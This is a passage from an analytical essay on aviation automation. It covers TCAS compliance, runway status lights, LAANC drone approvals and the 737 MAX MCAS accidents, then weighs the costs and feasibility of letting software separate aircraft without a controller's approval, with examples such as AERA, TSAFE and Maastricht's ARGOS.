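Among aircraft that passed within a mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, the vertical gap after an order to climb averaged 625 feet for the two aircraft whose pilots followed it and 297 feet for the 17 whose pilots did nothing. In one case it was 24 feet. With so few aircraft, the averages are rough, but the difference is in the expected direction.

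The study didn't examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged there was no danger. Pilots ordered to level off may have waited to do so until they reached their cleared level. Radar tracks also have errors, and the researchers wanted to check the results against onboard recordings.

In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS could not give crews orders on 2 percent. It was not operating on 1.4 percent, and on another 0.6 percent it was in a mode that gives only warnings.

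### Letting the autopilot fly it

Having the autopilot fly the order could address late or weak responses by pilots. Airbus developed a function that does this, and the European regulator certified it for the A380 in August 2009, according to the company's announcement, *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009). When the autopilot is on, it makes the climb or descent while the crew watch, and they can veto the order but no longer carry it out themselves. When the autopilot is off, the pilots fly the order by following guidance on their displays.

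According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have the function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of the A330s and A320-family aircraft in operation had it.

The evidence of benefit comes mostly from simulation. SESAR's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) describes computer models of encounters with different response delays, shares of equipped aircraft and rates of compliance. If the autopilot responded within 4 seconds, safety improved significantly in every combination. The researchers also tried issuing orders 3 seconds later, with the autopilot responding after 2 seconds, which looked promising because a later order is less likely to be unnecessary. Airbus, which sells the function, was one of the organisations that approved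 the report.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment in which pilots fully complied with the advisories in 68 percent of runs. Automatic responses increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for crossing climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. The published summary doesn't explain why. An instruction to make a crossing climb looks wrong on a traffic display, so pilots may have intervened to stop the automatic response.

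European radar data are also inconclusive. Crews of the A320 family correctly followed 22 of 76 orders to climb or descend, and crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 correctly followed 14 of 39. The Airbus rate is slightly lower, but the samples are small, and the study doesn't separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without it. Comparing aircraft with and without the function would be most useful, and Eurocontrol or the airlines could do so with data they already collect.

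The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, accepts letting the autopilot fly collision avoidance manoeuvres, with conditions. In its position paper *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2014), it asks for a warning before the aircraft moves, manoeuvres gentle enough to avoid injuries in the cabin, and a way for the pilot to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre.

Automatic flying doesn't solve the problem of missing data. In 2006 a business jet's transponder stopped transmitting over Brazil, so TCAS on a Boeing 737 could not detect the jet. The two aircraft collided, killing all 154 people on the 737. TCAS also issues no resolution advisories (instructions to climb or descend) close to the ground, so it could not issue one before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

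A successor, ACAS X, is now an accepted alternative. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, ACAS X should cut collision risk by about 20 percent while giving fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Fewer needless orders might also make pilots more willing to obey the rest.

### Red lights on the runway

Runway status lights are meant to prevent collisions when an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway that another aircraft is using. Older warning systems alerted the tower, where a controller had to understand the alarm, choose which aircraft to call and radio its crew. Those steps took time, and an aircraft near the end of its takeoff run covers more than 200 feet a second. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, therefore recommended a system that would warn crews directly.

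The lights are red and set into the pavement. Software combines surface radar with position signals from aircraft and vehicles. When an aircraft is landing or taking off, lights come on where taxiways meet the runway. A second set comes on in front of an aircraft lined up for take-off if something is on the runway ahead or about to enter it. The lights at each taxiway go out three or four seconds before the departing aircraft reaches that point, so that crossing traffic doesn't wait longer than necessary.

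The controller has lost only the job of passing on the warning. Pilots still need a clearance to enter the runway or take off, and an unlit light doesn't give them one. If the controller clears them but the lights are red, the pilots must stop and tell the controller, so the lights can block a mistaken clearance.

The FAA evaluated the lights on one runway at Dallas–Fort Worth starting in 2005. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that the runway had 10 incursions in the 29 months before the test and 3 in the 29 months after it began. The FAA later installed the lights at 20 airports.

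With only thirteen events, a split at least this favourable would happen by chance about one time in 22 even if the lights had made no difference and traffic had stayed the same. The FAA may also have picked a runway with an unusually bad record, which would probably have improved anyway. Still, the mechanism is simple, and a false red light usually causes only a short delay. The main danger is that pilots may stop trusting the lights after seeing many false ones, or brake hard for one during a safe take-off.

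### Drone permits by map square

Commercial drone pilots in the United States need permission to fly in controlled airspace around airports. FAA staff used to examine each request by hand, which could take weeks or months. Since 2017, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) has approved most routine requests within seconds, through apps that private companies run.

The FAA divides the airspace into squares one minute of latitude by one minute of longitude, roughly a mile across. For each square, staff who know the local traffic set a maximum height for automatic approval, from zero beside a runway to 400 feet in more distant squares. LAANC compares the request with that limit and with any temporary restrictions.

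Suppose a photographer wants to film a roof with a drone at 100 feet, in a map square where the limit is 200 feet. LAANC approves the flight at once. If the photographer asks for 300 feet, the request goes to a person at the air traffic facility, who may consider the exact place, the time of day and the runway in use. The limit does not reflect any of these.

People now approve the limit for each square instead of each flight. They can take much more care over each decision, because one limit may cover thousands of flights. But a mistake in a limit affects every flight in that square until someone corrects it, rather than the single flight that a mistaken permit would affect. The limits need review whenever a flight path changes or a hospital builds a helipad.

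LAANC covers more than 700 airports and has issued more than a million approvals. It is hard to tell how safe the approved flights were. The FAA receives over 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but a pilot who glimpses a drone can't see whether its operator had permission. To find out, the agency would need to match sightings with approved flights and publish the result. LAANC also doesn't address people who fly without requesting approval.

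### The 737 MAX and a single sensor

The removal with the worst outcome was in the cockpit of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise more readily at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). American rules require the force needed to pull back the control column to keep increasing as the aircraft nears a stall. Boeing met this requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

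MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing first limited each movement to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so MCAS would also work at low speed.

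With a faulty sensor, the sequence went like this:

1. The sensor gives a reading that is far too high.
2. After the pilots raise the flaps, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
3. A pilot presses the trim switches on the control column to move it back, which interrupts MCAS.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS starts again because the reading is still too high.

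On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutoff for MCAS, because a pilot near a stall might be pulling back when MCAS was meant to act. Two switches could cut all electric power to the trim, but the crew first had to recognise what was happening, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. A wheel in the cockpit turned when the stabiliser moved, but the crew got no message explaining why.

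On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered this fault, cut the power to the trim and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

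Boeing had told airlines about the procedure before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off on 10 March 2019. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the stabiliser made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Boeing had counted on pilots as the backup, but the NTSB found in 2019 that it had tested their reactions to the stabiliser movement alone. The tests left out the stall warning and the messages about unreliable speed and height that a failed sensor also set off, so they were easier than the problem pilots would face.

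The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020, after grounding the 737 MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, because with only two sensors it can't determine which one is wrong. Shutting off is acceptable because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The system now acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of repeatedly, and the pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the column. Pilots also train for the failure in a simulator.

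### Why one removal failed so badly

| Case | Time for a person to act | Data | Task | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS order | About 35 seconds | Direct from the other aircraft's transponder | Climb, descend or limit vertical speed | The pilots, who fly it themselves |
| TCAS flown by autopilot | About 35 seconds | The same | The same | The pilots, by disengaging the autopilot |
| Runway status lights | Often seconds | Surface radar and position signals, shared with the tower | Show red | The controller can switch them off |
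| LAANC | Hours or days in most cases | Height limits and temporary restrictions | Permit flights below the limit | The FAA can change the limit or restrict the airspace |
| MCAS as first built | Seconds | One sensor | Move the stabiliser nose-down | The pilots, once they had recognised the fault |

MCAS was unsafe even though its task was about as narrow as that of the runway lights, because a false reading could do more harm. A false red light keeps an aircraft waiting. When MCAS received a false angle-of-attack reading, it repeatedly pushed the nose of a healthy aircraft towards the ground.

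Independent data helped TCAS at Überlingen, where it worked out correct orders for both aircraft while Zurich's alarms were partly off and its controller was busy. But TCAS is not fully independent of ground radar, which gets aircraft heights from the same transponders. One bad height report can therefore mislead both TCAS and the controller. The runway lights share even more of their data with the tower, so they protect against a controller who is looking elsewhere but not against bad surveillance data.

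Being able to stop an automatic action helps little if pilots lack the time or information to do so. Pilots could always cut power to the stabiliser trim, just as they can disengage an autopilot that is flying a TCAS order. But a TCAS crew hears the order and sees the vertical speed it requires, while the Lion Air crews had to work out from the aircraft's behaviour that a function they had never heard of was moving the stabiliser.

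Ground software that sent avoidance orders directly to aircraft would have to meet the same tests. TCAS leaves out the controller mainly because there is too little time to involve one, but that reason doesn't apply to aircraft A's climb, since several minutes remain before A and B lose separation. LAANC applies a rule settled in advance, so nobody has to decide quickly. But a drone stays on the ground when LAANC refuses its flight, whereas A and B keep flying towards each other if software or a person refuses A's climb.

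## How much money would fewer people save?

When there is time to ask a controller or pilot, the case for removing their approval is mostly about money. It rests on three claims: controllers and pilots are expensive to employ, there are too few of them, and controllers' workload limits how many aircraft can fly. If all three are true, letting software carry out its proposals without approval would save wages, ease the shortages and reduce delays.

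### What controllers cost

EUROCONTROL's *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025) compares 38 European providers of air traffic control. An hour of a controller's time on duty cost an average of €152 in 2024. Employing controllers cost €3.46 billion, or 33 percent of the €10.47 billion that the providers spent, so removing every controller would still leave two-thirds of the cost. The rest of the money went on other staff, equipment, buildings and finance. The providers employed 2.1 other people for every controller handling traffic.

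EUROCONTROL measures output in composite flight-hours, which are hours of flight plus an allowance for take-offs and landings. Controllers handled 0.98 of these for each hour on duty. The figure is this low, even though controllers watch a dozen aircraft at once, because a flight also needs tower controllers, many sectors have two people, and time on duty includes breaks. So controllers cost €155 per composite flight-hour.

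### Are there too few controllers?

The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 fully certified controllers for the United States, but the agency had about 11,000 in April 2026. Another 4,000 were in training, including about 1,000 who had certified at another facility and were learning the traffic at a new one. New recruits take two to three years to qualify. In the 2025 financial year the FAA hired 2,028 trainees but lost 1,460 people, a net gain of 568. The losses combine retirements, promotions and resignations with failures in training, so they don't show what share of trainees fail.

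The size of the shortage depends heavily on how the FAA calculates it. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that the agency and the controllers' union, NATCA, developed the previous target of 14,633 together in 2023. To allow for leave, training and other time away from traffic, the FAA multiplies the number of controllers it needs on duty by a factor that it has now cut from 2.14 to 1.87. That change alone would lower the old target to about 12,800. NATCA says the FAA left the union out of the new plan, and FLYING reports that the union disputes the staffing model.

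The United States has more controllers relative to traffic than it did in 2000. The workforce, including trainees, is 3 percent smaller, but traffic is 16 percent lower. In 2025, however, the average controller spent only 4.0 hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008. The FAA wants to use scheduling software to raise this to more than 5 hours. Going from 4 to 5 hours would add as much time handling traffic as having 25 percent more controllers, while the gap between the present workforce and the staffing target is only 14 percent. The target may already assume part of that gain, and longer stretches of handling traffic could tire controllers. The software would only draw up rosters, so controllers would still approve every clearance.

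Travel Extra's *PAPER flight-strips and outdated radio, Ryanair calls (again) on French government* reports that French controllers train for five years, compared with less than two in Britain and Ireland, and that 30 percent of French controllers are due to retire by 2035. These figures come from Ryanair's account of a French Senate report, and Ryanair is campaigning for reform.

*Air traffic control delays in Europe* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, suggests that hiring alone doesn't prevent delays. France's provider, DSNA, increased its number of en-route controllers by 16 percent in roughly the decade to 2023, while the number of flights it handled grew by 10 percent. Yet it caused a third of the delay minutes attributed to European providers between 2015 and 2025. Germany's provider had fewer controllers and less traffic by the end of the period, but its controllers'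 total hours on duty rose by 8 percent, which IATA attributes to overtime. The average cost of employing a German controller rose from €209,000 in 2015 to €316,000 in 2023.

### What delay costs

If too few controllers turn up, the provider merges sectors. The merged sector has a lower traffic limit than the separate ones had together, so the surplus flights wait at the gate.

IATA puts the cost of delays within the providers' control at €17.5 billion over 2015–2025, including €6.6 billion for passengers' lost time. It attributes 48 percent of the total to lack of capacity and 23 percent to lack of staff. These categories overlap, because a provider that permanently has too few controllers to open all its sectors may report this as "capacity" and use "staffing" for short-term absences such as sickness. In Calder's *Ryanair boss warns of air traffic control delays and rowdy passengers*, Ryanair's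 chief executive, Michael O'Leary, calls the capacity restrictions "mythical" and says they are staff shortages. He is partly right, but IATA points out that traffic can also exceed the limit with every sector open. More controllers wouldn't help much then, but software that let each sector take more aircraft would.

EUROCONTROL estimates that 29.6 million minutes of delay cost airspace users €3.9 billion in 2024, the highest figure it has recorded and more than the cost of employing all the controllers. Bad weather caused much of the delay. In summer 2026, capacity and staffing accounted for 49 percent of en-route delay and thunderstorms for 43 percent (Fink, 2026, *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*).

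A business case based on 2024 would overstate the present problem. Delay per flight fell by 17 percent in summer 2026, although traffic grew by 2.4 percent. *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* (Orban, 2026) reports that delay at Maastricht more than halved while traffic stayed about the same. The longer-term forecast is worse, at least for France. The Connexion's *France warned over future flight delay risks* cites a EUROCONTROL projection that French delays could cost airlines €1.3 billion a year by 2030 and €1.7 billion by 2035.

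### What pilots cost

The best-known estimate for pilots is from 2017, when the investment bank UBS calculated that pilotless aircraft could save $35 billion a year. Of this, $31 billion would come from pilots, $3 billion from their training and $1 billion from fuel (Fortune, 2017). According to the South China Morning Post, UBS thought the saving could cut fares by an average of 11 percent at American airlines and 4 percent at European ones, with 8 percent at Ryanair. UBS took these percentages from airlines' total costs, so they roughly indicate pilots' share of those costs, which is much smaller than the share for aircraft and fuel.

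Bouchard and Baggioni, of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, estimate that autonomous flight could save up to $110 billion a year. If UBS was roughly right about pilots' pay, most of that saving must come from elsewhere. Neither UBS, which wrote for investors looking for profitable industries, nor Oliver Wyman, which advises companies on changing their business, would have to certify the aircraft or sell seats on it.

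Pilots may also become scarce. CBS News reported in 2017 that airlines would need to find and train 637,000 new ones. A shortage of pilots can ground flights, but the second pilot's workload doesn't limit how many aircraft fit in a sector, so the claim about workload applies only to controllers.

### A two-hour flight

The controllers for a two-hour flight within Europe cost €310, at €155 per flight-hour. Including the allowance for take-off and landing would raise this, and the other air traffic control figures below, by about a quarter.

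Suppose each pilot costs the airline €150,000 a year, including pension and social charges, and flies 700 hours. That is €214 an hour, or about €860 for two pilots over two hours. At €100,000 a year, the total would be about €570. As a rough check, South China Morning Post's *Pilotless planes could save airlines US$35 billion, UBS says* puts commercial airlines' saving on pilots at $26 billion, which is about $700 for each of the roughly 37 million flights they operated in 2017.

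| Change | Most it could save on this flight |
|---|---|
| No controllers at all | €310 |
| One en-route controller does the work of two | €120 |
| Same controllers, but no delay from capacity or staffing | €170 |
| No pilots | €860 |
| One pilot instead of two | €430 |
| Two pilots aboard, with one resting in cruise (eMCO) | Nothing |

The €120 is half the cost of en-route controllers, who account for €2.65 billion of the €3.46 billion. This is a high estimate, because some sectors already have only one controller, and centres are still testing whether one can safely replace two in the others. The €170 is 49 percent of the average delay cost, which was €173 per flight-hour in 2024.

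Removing one pilot from the cockpit would directly save more than even removing every controller, and Europe has no plan to cut controllers that far. Including the value of preventing delay narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In air traffic control, preventing delay is worth €170, more than the €120 from halving the en-route workforce. A provider can't collect both in full from the same change, because a controller freed from one sector can either leave the payroll or open another sector to reduce delay.

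The cockpit's advantage disappears with eMCO, the most modest of the three changes to the crew. A two-hour flight needs both pilots for take-off and landing, so letting one rest in between saves no wages. eMCO would save money on long flights, where airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest in turn. If it let two pilots fly a 12-hour flight that now needs three, it would save about €2,570 at the same assumed pay. Europe's safety regulator is not yet satisfied that this would be safe.

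### More traffic for each controller

Software can also save money by helping each controller handle more aircraft, without removing anyone's approval. Maastricht pays the most in Europe, €375 per controller-hour, but its controllers also handle the most traffic, 2.23 flight-hours for each hour on duty. They therefore cost €168 per flight-hour, only €13 more than the average. Most providers couldn't match that productivity, because Maastricht has no airports to serve.

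If the average controller handled 20 percent more traffic for the same pay, the cost of controllers would fall from €155 to €129 per flight-hour, or by about €50 on a two-hour flight. Better conflict probes, data link and rosters could all contribute. The provider would gain this money only if traffic grew or it replaced fewer retiring controllers. With about a third of French controllers leaving by 2035, DSNA could cut its workforce this way without dismissing anyone, but it would then have fewer controllers available to reduce its delays.

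This weakens the economic case for removing the controller's approval. The relevant saving is only the extra amount saved when software acts alone instead of helping a controller, which is less than the full €120. If pressing "accept" takes 5 seconds and a controller does it 20 times an hour, dropping the approval frees less than two minutes an hour. It would free much more time if controllers no longer had to keep a mental picture of the traffic, but then they could hardly take over when the software failed.

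### What would reduce the savings

New equipment is expensive and can arrive late or not at all. European providers invested €1.47 billion in 2024, equal to more than half of what they spent on employing en-route controllers. Denmark's provider, Naviair, recorded €17.6 million in exceptional costs, mainly because it wrote off a project to run airport towers remotely. Ryanair says France's modernisation projects are 13 years late. Certifying and maintaining software that sends clearances without approval would add to these costs. In 2024, the number of maintenance technicians at European providers rose by 5.9 percent and the number of controllers by 1.4 percent.

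A provider also has to keep enough controllers to cope if the software stops. If it kept a quarter of the freed controllers on standby, the €120 saving would fall to €90. The standby controllers would also need regular practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

Some of the cockpit's work would move to the ground. Swissinfo quotes UBS as expecting either pilotless flights or one pilot on board with a remote pilot on the ground. Bouchard and Baggioni imagined each ground pilot monitoring up to five flights, with a dedicated ground pilot for any aircraft in an emergency. At the same pay, a ground pilot who watched five flights would cost €86 per two-hour flight, and the saving from removing one pilot would fall from €430 to about €340. If each ground pilot could watch only two flights, the saving would fall to €215. The airline would also need spare ground pilots for days when a storm put many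 flights in trouble at once, and a secure data link that never failed.

Old and new aircraft would be in service together for decades. Airliners often fly for 20 years or more, and many in Europe still can't load a route from a text message. As long as some crews need voice clearances, a control centre needs controllers who can give them. An airline with both one-pilot and two-pilot aircraft would have to train and roster its crews separately, and it couldn't always replace a broken aircraft with one of the other kind.

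A system that needed fewer controllers might be less exposed to strikes, but the attempt to build one could provoke them. Strikes account for 15 percent of the delay costs in IATA's study, or €2.6 billion over 11 years, not counting cancelled flights. A two-day French strike in July 2025 led to nearly 3,000 cancellations and cost the industry about €120 million, according to The Independent's *The £104m impact of French air-traffic control strikes revealed*. Halving the cost of Europe's en-route controllers would save about €1.3 billion a year, but 22 days of strikes on that scale would cancel out a year's savings.

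### Would passengers accept it?

Passengers can't tell whether a controller pressed "accept", but they would notice an empty cockpit. In the 2017 UBS survey of 8,000 people, 54 percent said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17 percent said they would be willing. The survey is old and asked about flights that nobody could book, so it is weak evidence of what people would do if offered a cheaper ticket. UBS thought most people might be willing by the middle of the century.

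But a little reluctance among passengers would cancel the saving. On a two-hour flight with 150 passengers, €860 is less than €6 each. At an average fare of €80, the airline would lose the whole saving if 11 passengers chose a competitor. Keeping one pilot might worry fewer people, but it would save only half as much.

### What the industry is asking for

The airlines that complain most about delay are asking for more controllers. O'Leary wants the European Union to fine providers that are not fully staffed for the first flights of the day. IATA calls for investment in capacity, the workforce and newer equipment. The French Senate (2026) has published a similar proposal, under which DSNA would use money from airline charges to recruit faster and promise better performance in return.

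Providers want permission to spend more. CANSO, their trade association, says in *New EU report highlights need for greater investment* that recruiting and training enough controllers remains a huge challenge, and that Europe's cost-efficiency targets should leave more room for long-term capacity. Those targets limit the charges that airlines pay, so although airlines also see the need for capacity, they disagree with providers about who should pay for it. Some providers are shorter of capacity than others. Britain's NATS told Calder that it handled almost 24 percent of European flights in 2025 and caused 1.3 percent of the delay.

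IFATCA (2026), the controllers' international federation, describes an ageing workforce and recruitment bottlenecks. It accepts new tools but holds that controllers must remain the final authority. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping that authority, though a union could also gain from software that made the job easier to staff.

Airbus has explored one-pilot cruise for its long-range A350. An aircraft that needs one fewer pilot on a 12-hour flight saves airlines money, which makes it easier to sell. Bouchard and Baggioni expected pilots to oppose such changes and regulators to demand a lot of evidence before allowing them.

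## Can software keep aircraft apart without a controller's approval?

Employing far fewer en-route controllers makes sense only if software can resolve conflicts and send clearances without them. The FAA planned such a system more than forty years ago, and NASA and EUROCONTROL have since built prototypes. In normal service, though, controllers still decide how to resolve conflicts.

### The FAA's first attempt

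The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) described a system that would take over routine separation of en-route traffic. (AERA originally stood for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control.) Computers would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts and choose the changes that disturbed each flight least. They would then send the clearances by data link or synthetic voice and check the replies. Controllers could intervene at any point and would always be available to talk to crews, but they would no longer need to picture the whole traffic flow.

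Fuel was a large part of the case. Until shortly before, procedures had kept flights from New York to Washington at 16,000 to 17,000 feet, where they burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel than at the more efficient 24,000 to 26,000. Such rules separated whole streams of traffic because controllers didn't have time to coordinate each flight with their neighbours. The FAA estimated that lifting the rule on one restricted airway in the Northeast would create a potential conflict only 1 percent of the time.

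The FAA expected to introduce this automation in stages. Some controllers would first receive a version that predicted conflicts, worked out how to resolve them and composed the clearances, but left the controller to issue them. This is level 4 on Sheridan's scale. Full AERA, whose final phase became known as AERA 3, would also send the clearances. It needed new computers with more capacity than the existing ones.

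Those computers were part of the Advanced Automation System (AAS), a much larger project to replace the FAA's equipment, and AERA 3 depended on the AAS. *Key Aspects of FAA's Plans* (1985), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA would write AERA's functions into the AAS contract before running some of its planned simulation tests. GAO (1990) reported that the first site's readiness demonstration was delayed by 13 months, from January 1994 to February 1995.

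Congress cancelled the AAS in 1994, although the official analysis found that its benefits exceeded its costs, according to Nelson (2024), who worked on that analysis at MITRE. He writes in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that the people involved have never agreed on what went wrong, though many of his colleagues thought the FAA had tried to change too much at once. *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, links the serious cost and schedule problems to poor planning, testing and oversight, and says the FAA broke the programme into more manageable pieces.

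AERA 3 ended because the programme around it failed. The FAA never put its software into service, so we can learn little from its end about whether the software could have kept aircraft apart. The software's conflict prediction survived in the conflict probe URET.

### A second program for the last few minutes

In 2001 Heinz Erzberger, who had led NASA's work on CTAS, proposed the Automated Airspace concept. A main program on the ground finds conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead and sends new paths to the aircraft by data link. No controller approves these clearances. Controllers look after aircraft without a suitable data link and deal with emergencies and other unusual cases.

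A separate program, the Tactical Separation Assisted Flight Environment (TSAFE), covers roughly the last two or three minutes before a loss of separation. It sends a simple order, such as a turn or a new altitude, without looking for the most efficient path. The order keeps the aircraft apart while the main program or a controller works out what to do next. TCAS remains on board as the last safeguard.

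The main program might clear aircraft A to flight level 370 in the first minute. If that message never arrived, TSAFE would take over between minute 4.4 and minute 5.4, two to three minutes before A and B would lose separation at minute 7.4.

Splitting the work makes the safety-critical part easier to test. The main program has to weigh fuel, weather and arrival times, so it is large and can fail in many ways. TSAFE only has to find a manoeuvre that is safe for a few minutes, and its predictions are more accurate over such a short time. It projects each aircraft's path from its current velocity as well as from its planned route, so it can catch an aircraft that isn't following its clearance.

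The protection depends on how independent the two programs are. Both use the same surveillance data, so one bad height report could cause errors in both. Two teams of programmers can also make the same mistake about how quickly aircraft climb.

TSAFE would also need a faster reply than today's data link guarantees. Suppose it tells A to climb at minute 5 and the crew take the full two minutes that European centres allow for a CPDLC reply. The climb would start at minute 7, but at 1,000 feet a minute it would have to start by minute 6.4. Either the autopilot would have to carry out the instruction without waiting for the crew, or the ground system would have to transmit it by voice over the radio.

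### NASA's simulations

From about 2007, Thomas Prevot's group at NASA's Ames Research Center tested a similar division of work in simulators. Software resolved the routine conflicts, and controllers handled those it passed to them. Early runs used about one, two and three times the traffic levels at the time.

In one experiment, over 99 percent of conflicts were resolved, but some aircraft lost separation, which the researchers traced to the complexity of particular sectors. The controllers thought they had stayed reasonably aware of the traffic. They found the arrangement highly acceptable at the lower traffic level and less so as traffic increased.

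A resolution rate of 99 percent would be too low in heavy traffic. The number of pairs of aircraft grows with the square of the traffic, so a sector with 10 conflicts an hour would have about 90 if traffic tripled. If 1 percent of those ended in a loss of separation, the sector would have nearly one an hour, which no control centre could accept.

The group's 2010 simulations added storms and arrival schedules. Martin, Homola and colleagues (2011) reported high throughput and excellent efficiency, but conflicts that appeared at short notice sometimes ended in a loss of separation, particularly with climbing and descending aircraft in complex traffic. The paths of these aircraft are the hardest to predict, and a late conflict leaves a controller little time to understand why the software has not resolved it.

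NASA also tested having pilots keep aircraft apart. Chamberlain, Chartrand and colleagues describe two coordinated experiments that used the same traffic scenarios. Controllers at Ames worked with automation on the ground, while pilots at NASA's Langley centre kept their own aircraft clear of others. The Langley arrangement removes the controller's approval but relies more on the crew.

### Maastricht's plan for simple flights

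ARGOS, the prototype at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, began as an idea for a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning. Under the basic rules described in EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019), ARGOS sends each flight straight to its exit point, lets it climb as soon as possible and keeps it high for as long as possible. It changes this plan when another aircraft is in the way. It must also put flights in order at the exit and keep them inside the centre's airspace.

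When ARGOS checks a plan for conflicts, it requires more distance between aircraft the further ahead it looks. Maastricht had widened these buffers by 2023, when Hendrickx presented the project to an American audience.

| Time ahead | Distance required in 2019 | Distance required in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 miles | 5 miles |
| 1 minute | 5.5 miles | 6 miles |
| 8 minutes | 6.5 miles | 8 miles |

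The extra distance allows for prediction errors. In the worst case, where the whole error brings two aircraft closer together, the 1.5 spare miles in the 2019 rule would cover an unexpected speed difference of about 11 knots over eight minutes, and the 3 spare miles in the 2023 rule would cover about 22 knots.

Wider buffers also lead to more unnecessary path changes. Suppose ARGOS predicts that two aircraft will pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes. Under the 2019 rule it could leave them alone, but under the 2023 rule it must change one of their paths. If the buffer shrinks evenly between the times in the table, the same 7-mile prediction would be acceptable four and a half minutes before they pass. Waiting would therefore avoid some unnecessary changes but leave less time to make the necessary ones.

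A buffer of this size does not cover a clearance that nobody has entered into the system. ARGOS has an advantage here because it automatically records every clearance it sends, whereas a busy controller may give a clearance by voice before typing it in.

### Which flights are simple?

Maastricht plans to give ARGOS full control of "basic" flights, while controllers handle "complex" ones with advice from the software. A basic flight might cross the airspace at one height and need little attention, while a complex one might change height several times or come close to several other aircraft. To tell the two kinds apart, the centre ran an experiment and trained a machine-learning model to identify basic flights and the factors that make a flight complex.

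A flight's category can change while it is in the air. Aircraft A, cruising at flight level 350 on a straight route, is a basic flight until aircraft B appears on a crossing route. A storm could also turn a stream of basic flights into complex ones within minutes. Software that sorts flights only when they enter the airspace would miss both changes.

Starting with overflights would also limit how much work ARGOS saves. According to EUROCONTROL, 80 percent of Maastricht's traffic climbs or descends in its airspace, so only about a fifth of flights cross at a constant height. Those flights take the least work, so controllers would save less than a fifth of their effort even if ARGOS handled all of them.

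Maastricht chose this plan to avoid turning controllers into monitors. Its strategy compares two routes to full automation. A centre can automate one function after another for every flight, until the software makes most decisions and people watch it. Or it can fully automate a small part of the traffic and gradually expand that part. Maastricht chose the second route, partly because a 2017 study there had described the idea that piecemeal automation leads to full automation as a myth.

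De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, give the fullest argument for dividing flights between the controller and the software. When a controller has to approve the software's proposals, the controller may have to repeat the whole analysis, which can take longer than finding a solution unaided. They compare this approval role to supervising a trainee. If the controller and the software each have their own flights, they can work in parallel, and the controller stays in practice.

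The weakness of this argument is that flights interact. If ARGOS controls aircraft A and a person controls aircraft B, and the two are on conflicting paths, somebody has to decide which one gives way. The controller may want to decide, because the software has no record of plans that exist only in the controller's head. But the controller will probably know less about A than about a flight they control directly, so the conflict could take longer to resolve than it does today.

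De Rooij and colleagues tried the idea with six working en-route controllers in 90-minute simulations. Each controller began with a different division of flights between controller and software, and could delegate flights to the software or take them back at any time. The software could keep automated flights apart from one another. The simulations had no wind, and pilots replied to data-link messages without delay.

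Almost all the controllers changed the division they were given. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* reports that 70 percent of the flights that entered and left at the same height were under automatic control for 95 percent of their time, compared with 50 percent of flights that had to change height. Three of the six controllers rejected automating an entire sector because they thought the choice should depend on the traffic, not on a boundary.

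The six controllers found the concept acceptable once they had some experience with it. But five of them commented favourably on giving every flight to the software, provided that it worked well and a supervising controller could take over at any moment. The supervisor's job would then be close to the monitoring that the concept was meant to avoid. A trial with six controllers and no wind can't settle which arrangement is safer, and none of them had to take over a crowded sector after a software failure.

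ARGOS was not yet in service in January 2026, according to Carvell and colleagues. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that will propose solutions and may carry them out by itself in certain conditions, such as at night. Night is a sensible time to start because one controller could probably handle all the traffic if the software stopped. That controller would have to be awake and at the screen, as the events at Zurich before the Überlingen collision showed.

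### The trainee controllers' exam

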